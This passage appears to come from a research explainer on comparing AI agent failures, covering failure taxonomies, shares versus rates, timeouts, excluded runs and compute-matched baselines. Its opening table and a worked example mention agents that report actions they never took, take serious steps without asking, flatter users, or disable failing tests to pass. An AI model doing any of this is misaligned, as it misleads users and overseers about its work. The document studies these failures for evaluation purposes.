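| Termination and resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Adherence | 26.8% | The agent ignores an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reports an action it never took |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | The agent takes a serious step without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | The agent is more certain than it should be |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The agent reveals private data |
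| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | The agent disables a failing test to make it pass |

Two people who separately labelled 95 posts reached an average kappa of 0.71, lower than for MAST. In those posts, the model that labelled the full collection was correct for 95 per cent of the failures it reported but found only 66 per cent of the failures people had identified. It was designed to favour precision, so the 6,623 failures it found are probably an undercount.

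The shares are also a poor guide to how often users encounter each failure. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall a failure they had experienced, the answers covered only 14 of the 23 categories. When users were shown written examples, at least one person reported experiencing each category. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, yet nobody had mentioned it unprompted. The ranking of categories on Reddit was almost uncorrelated with the ranking by experience (0.03). Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the ranking by experience is uncertain too.

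Users also rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice. A taxonomy built from complaints will therefore tend to miss some of these failures, while one built from traces can include them even if no user noticed them.

The choice of taxonomy can change the description of a run completely. Suppose an agent keeps visiting a blocked website, then guesses Turkey's growth rate just before its limit and tells the user it checked all four countries. Applying each set of definitions might give these labels:

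| Taxonomy | Likely labels |
|---|---|
| *AgentBench* | Completed |
| MAST | Repeated steps; checking too little or not at all |
| *UniACE* | Reasoning deficit |
| MANDATE | Running without progress; reporting an action it never took |

Of the four taxonomies, only MANDATE has labels that cover the agent misleading the user, and none has a label for the website refusing the agent access.

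## Comparing failure distributions

A chart of failure shares shows how a system's failures divide into categories. The shares add up to 100 per cent however many runs failed, so a category's share can be larger for an agent than for direct inference even when that kind of failure is rarer. Comparing the two systems' charts can therefore mislead readers about what the scaffold changed.

### Shares and rates

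If *n* of a system's *F* failures belong to one category, and the system attempted *N* tasks, then

failure share = n / F

failure rate = n / N

The share rises whenever the system's other failures fall faster than this one.

This happened in *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 77 everyday tasks such as planning a trip or comparing products. A language model scored each component of the result from 1 to 5, and every score below 5 counted as a deduction. The table compares four high-scoring systems with six cheap ones. The shares are calculated from the published rates.

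| Reason for the deduction | High-scoring: per 100 components | Cheap: per 100 components | High-scoring: share | Cheap: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed an unstated need | 16.5 | 22.3 | 29% | 29% |
| Research | 29.5 | 32.5 | 51% | 43% |
| Delivery of the final files | 11.3 | 21.4 | 20% | 28% |

The better systems lost slightly fewer points on research than the others and far fewer on delivery. Research therefore makes up a larger share of their lost points, even though they are not worse at it.

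### Failures hidden by an early ending

Failure rates can also mislead because some runs stop early. If a run overflows its context window, for example, we can't tell whether its answer would have been wrong.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It overflows on 40, answers 40 correctly and gets 20 wrong. A new scaffold then prevents every overflow, and a third of the 40 extra answers are wrong, the same rate as before.

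| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overflows | 40 | 0 |
| Right answers | 40 | 67 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 33 |
| Wrong answers as a share of failures | 33% | 100% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | 20% | 33% |
| Wrong answers as a share of finished runs | 33% | 33% |

Only the last row shows that the model answers no worse than before, and only because the example assumes that the rescued tasks were no harder than the rest. Without that assumption, the first set of results shows only that between 20 and 60 of the 100 answers would have been wrong if every run had finished.

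Researchers can uncover hidden failures by raising the time limit and running the tasks again. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the command-line test. Timeouts ended more than half of all failed runs, though the share ranged from 18 per cent with Gemini CLI to 68 per cent with Claude Code. With the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic scaffold. Limits up to 32 times as long closed most of that gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

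Much of the apparent difference in ability was therefore a difference in speed. But some tasks remained unsolved even when almost no runs timed out, so the timeouts had also hidden failures that had other causes.

### A scaffold that seemed to reveal reasoning errors

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026), in *Three Roles, One Model*, used hidden failures to explain a change in their results. They ran Qwen3-8B on 168 AppWorld tasks, first as an ordinary agent and then in a scaffold where one copy of the model summarised the history, another chose the next action, and a third corrected the code before it ran. With a compressed version of the model, successes rose from 5 to 10. GPT-4o assigned each failed run one main cause.

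| Main cause | Failures before | Failures after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or planning | 43 | 54 | 26.4% | 34.2% |
| Login details | 46 | 43 | 28.2% | 27.2% |
| Wrong parameters in a call to an app | 29 | 15 | 17.8% | 9.5% |
| Missing or misnamed call | 13 | 17 | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Context length | 1 | 0 | 0.6% | 0% |
| Everything else | 31 | 29 | 19.0% | 18.4% |

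McClendon and colleagues argue that the scaffold removed mechanical failures that had masked the model's weakness at planning, and that the model reasons no worse in the scaffold.

The drop in total failures explains very little of the change. If reasoning errors had stayed at 43, their share of failures would have risen only to 27.2 per cent. But they rose to 54, which is an increase from 25.6 to 32.1 per cent of all 168 tasks.

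Masking could still explain those 11, but context length probably didn't mask them, since it had caused only one failure. Wrong parameters are more likely to have done so because they caused 14 fewer failures. On the easiest tasks, however, reasoning errors rose from 11 to 18, while the published counts imply that wrong-parameter failures fell by only two or three. Login failures fell by five on those tasks, so some runs that got past the login may then have failed at planning.

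The scaffold may also have caused some of the new errors. The correcting copy of the model doesn't receive the history, and on the hardest tasks it sometimes invented values such as access tokens. The model completed one of those tasks without the scaffold but none with it.

The change in the rate of reasoning errors could also be due to chance, because each task ran only once in each set-up. If the two sets of runs were independent samples, a 95 per cent interval for the change would run from about −3 to +16 percentage points. A task-by-task comparison would be a better test, since it would show how many of the 29 runs with wrong parameters later failed at reasoning.

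### How accurate an unreliable agent has to be

An agent that often fails to finish has to be more accurate when it does finish. Take the completion rates of the small financial models, which were 99.67 per cent for direct inference, 79.92 per cent for a single agent and 72.01 per cent for a team. Suppose direct inference is right on 60 per cent of the tasks it completes. That accuracy and all the others in this example are invented. To match direct inference over all tasks, another system needs an accuracy on completed tasks of

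0.60 × 0.9967 / completion rate

This comes to about 75 per cent for the single agent and 83 per cent for the team.

| Set-up | Accuracy on completed tasks | Accuracy on all tasks | Accuracy on all tasks with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inference | 60% | 59.8% | – |
| Single agent | 75% | 59.9% | 71.9% |
| Team | 83% | 59.8% | 76.5% |

Leaving out unfinished runs would give the single agent a 15-point lead over one-pass answering and the team a 23-point lead, while counting those runs as wrong would produce a three-way tie.

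The last column shows the effect of switching to direct inference whenever an agent fails to finish, as Wang and Brorsson recommend. For the single agent, the calculation is

0.7992 × 0.75 + 0.2008 × 0.9967 × 0.60 ≈ 0.72

The gain depends on the failed tasks being no harder than average. If direct inference were right on only 30 per cent of them, total accuracy would be about 66 per cent. A fallback also can't help with silent failures, because the scaffold doesn't detect them.

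Direct inference took an average of 12.4 seconds per task and the single agent took 23.3, so retrying a fifth of the tasks with direct inference would add only about 2.5 seconds to the agent's average.

### Runs that researchers leave out

When a timeout or execution error interrupted an attempt, Huang and colleagues excluded it and reran the task until an attempt completed. A completed run with missing or invalid output scored zero. Their pass rates therefore measure the quality of an agent's work when it finishes, not how often a user would get a good result on the first attempt.

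The rule probably made little difference for most of the systems tested, which averaged under nine minutes per task and were allowed 50 minutes for each of two steps. It may have mattered more for Qwen3.7-Plus, whose running time averaged 13 minutes with a standard deviation of 29 minutes. In *ClawBench*, where timeouts were common, excluding them would almost double GLM-5's score.

Excluding infrastructure faults is easier to justify, because the agent didn't cause them. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up programs, reports 768 scored runs for its main group of agents. It lists another 345 runs interrupted by server failures, cancellations and similar errors, and replaces them with new or continued runs. It still counts an agent's own timeouts and memory failures against it.

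The boundary is harder to draw when an agent can damage its own test environment. *InfraBench* (2026), where agents repair and manage computer systems, allows an unscored retry only if the fault occurs before the agent starts work. Any damage the agent does counts against it, so it can't get another attempt by breaking the system.

Exclusions do little harm if they are few and the study reports them. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) scored 2,062 of the 2,073 runs in its additional experiments, so the missing 11 could change the overall result by at most about half a percentage point. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI tested two models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solved 70 per cent of those 477, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8 to 71.4 per cent.

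Some recorded failures are caused by faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues found problems in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Agents had passed five of these at most 15 per cent of the time, often because the tests rejected valid solutions. Repairing the tasks raised those pass rates above 50 per cent. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro* are broken, so some solutions counted as failures on that benchmark may be correct.

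### Equal turns or equal tokens

Two systems with the same turn limit can use very different amounts of text, so a study also has to choose which resource to hold equal. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six possibilities: reasoning tokens, total tokens, cost, time, number of independent answers and number of tool calls.

The choice matters most for debates between agents. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, they make *KT* calls. From the second round on, they also read the other agents' latest answers. Let *r* be the share of the tokens in one ordinary call that the model writes itself. The debate then uses as many tokens as

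KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers from one model. For five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, that makes 20 answers. A comparison with equal calls would give the single model only 10.

Many studies compare a team of agents with only a single answer. In nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons where a team beat a single answer and the study also tested a stronger baseline that used several answers. The team's advantage disappeared against the stronger baseline in 53 of them. In one of the studies, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a majority vote over five separate answers 74.7 per cent. The vote used only the debate's first-round answers, so it must also have taken less computation.

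He therefore credits a team with a gain only if the rival system used at least as much of the chosen resource. If a rival used no more than the team and performed at least as well, he rules out a gain.

Systems given equal token budgets don't necessarily use the same number of tokens. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) matched the reasoning budgets it requested, not the reported token counts, which it described as unreliable. With a budget of 100 tokens, a team of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents working in sequence scored 46.2 per cent on one test, compared with 33.3 per cent for a single agent. But the team also wrote 527 words of visible text, while the single agent wrote 138. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent led by 55.1 to 50.7 per cent.

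### Categories that don't match

Two charts may also label the same behaviour differently. If a single agent repeats a search until it runs out of turns, its chart shows a step limit. If a sub-agent does the same and returns nothing, the team's chart may show a delegation failure. The scaffold can also keep a category nearly empty. *AgentBench*, for example, trimmed histories and so recorded few context overflows.

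Broad categories based on the final event are safer for comparing set-ups. A study can sort every attempt into right answers, wrong answers, unreadable output, overflows, expired limits and crashes. It can then describe the team's failed hand-offs separately, since direct inference never delegates and so cannot fail that way.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers at Apple and their critics argued over this kind of classification in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles to solve by direct inference, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with *N* disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move.

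Accuracy collapsed at around eight disks for most models. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning was fundamentally limited.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the grading counted practical limits as reasoning failures. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, so answers to the largest puzzles could not fit within the models' token limits. Some models also wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Several could write a correct program for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to draw firm statistical conclusions.

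He also objected to the grading of a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river under certain rules. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the grader had marked the models wrong for failing to find one.

Shojaee and colleagues then removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river puzzles with six or more pairs, but they defended their main finding. The eight-disk Hanoi puzzle takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Most models also failed the river puzzle with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. In a revised comment, Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the token limit, but suggests the models stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write.

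The first illegal move appears near the beginning of the list, which is strong evidence against the explanation that the model simply stopped writing. If it had, the list would be correct but incomplete.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the effect of output length directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. On solvable river-crossing puzzles, it succeeded even with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

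The critics were therefore right about the impossible puzzles and the longest lists, but output limits don't explain the collapse at eight disks. It remains an open question whether that collapse shows a fundamental limit. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately tested whether models could carry out the 255 moves without a mistake, which is a different skill from writing a program that does it. They also analysed only answers in the requested format, so their results can't show how often the models failed to follow it.

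### A procedure for a fair comparison

A fair comparison uses the same model, settings and tasks in both set-ups. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single agents used nearly twice as many tokens as teams because the single agents' tasks included the kind that uses the most tokens.

Before the first run, the researchers should write down the limits on turns, tokens, time and money, and the rules for retries and infrastructure faults. They should also fix one list of possible endings for both set-ups and decide which to record when a run fits more than one. If a limit stops many runs, they can repeat those tasks with a higher limit to see how the runs might otherwise have ended.

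They should then pair the results task by task. The table gives invented results for 100 tasks.

| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Agent unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inference right | 50 | 4 | 6 |
| Direct inference wrong | 10 | 16 | 14 |

Both set-ups get 60 tasks right, but they solve different sets of tasks. Direct inference solves 6 of the 20 tasks the agent didn't finish, so using it as a fallback for those tasks would raise the agent's total to 66. Calculating this gain requires paired results, because the two totals don't show which tasks each set-up solved.

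Pairing also prevents a shared fault from looking like a difference. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), the tests for the same five tasks timed out in both scaffolds. The timeouts lowered both scores without favouring either scaffold.

Published results should include the number of runs with each ending and the rate of each ending over all attempts, with excluded runs listed separately. The error rate among finished runs is also useful. Results can include shares of failures as long as the total number of failures appears beside them.

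Evaluators should run each task several times, because an agent's results vary even between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. An improvement of two or three points, measured with one run per task, may therefore be noise.

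Every difference also needs an uncertainty interval. In the paired example, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in accuracy is about ±9 percentage points. It would be about ±14 if the two set-ups had worked on separate sets of 100 tasks. A hard task tends to fail every time it is run, so three runs of each of 100 tasks don't give 300 independent results. When tasks run more than once, the calculation should therefore resample whole tasks instead of individual runs.
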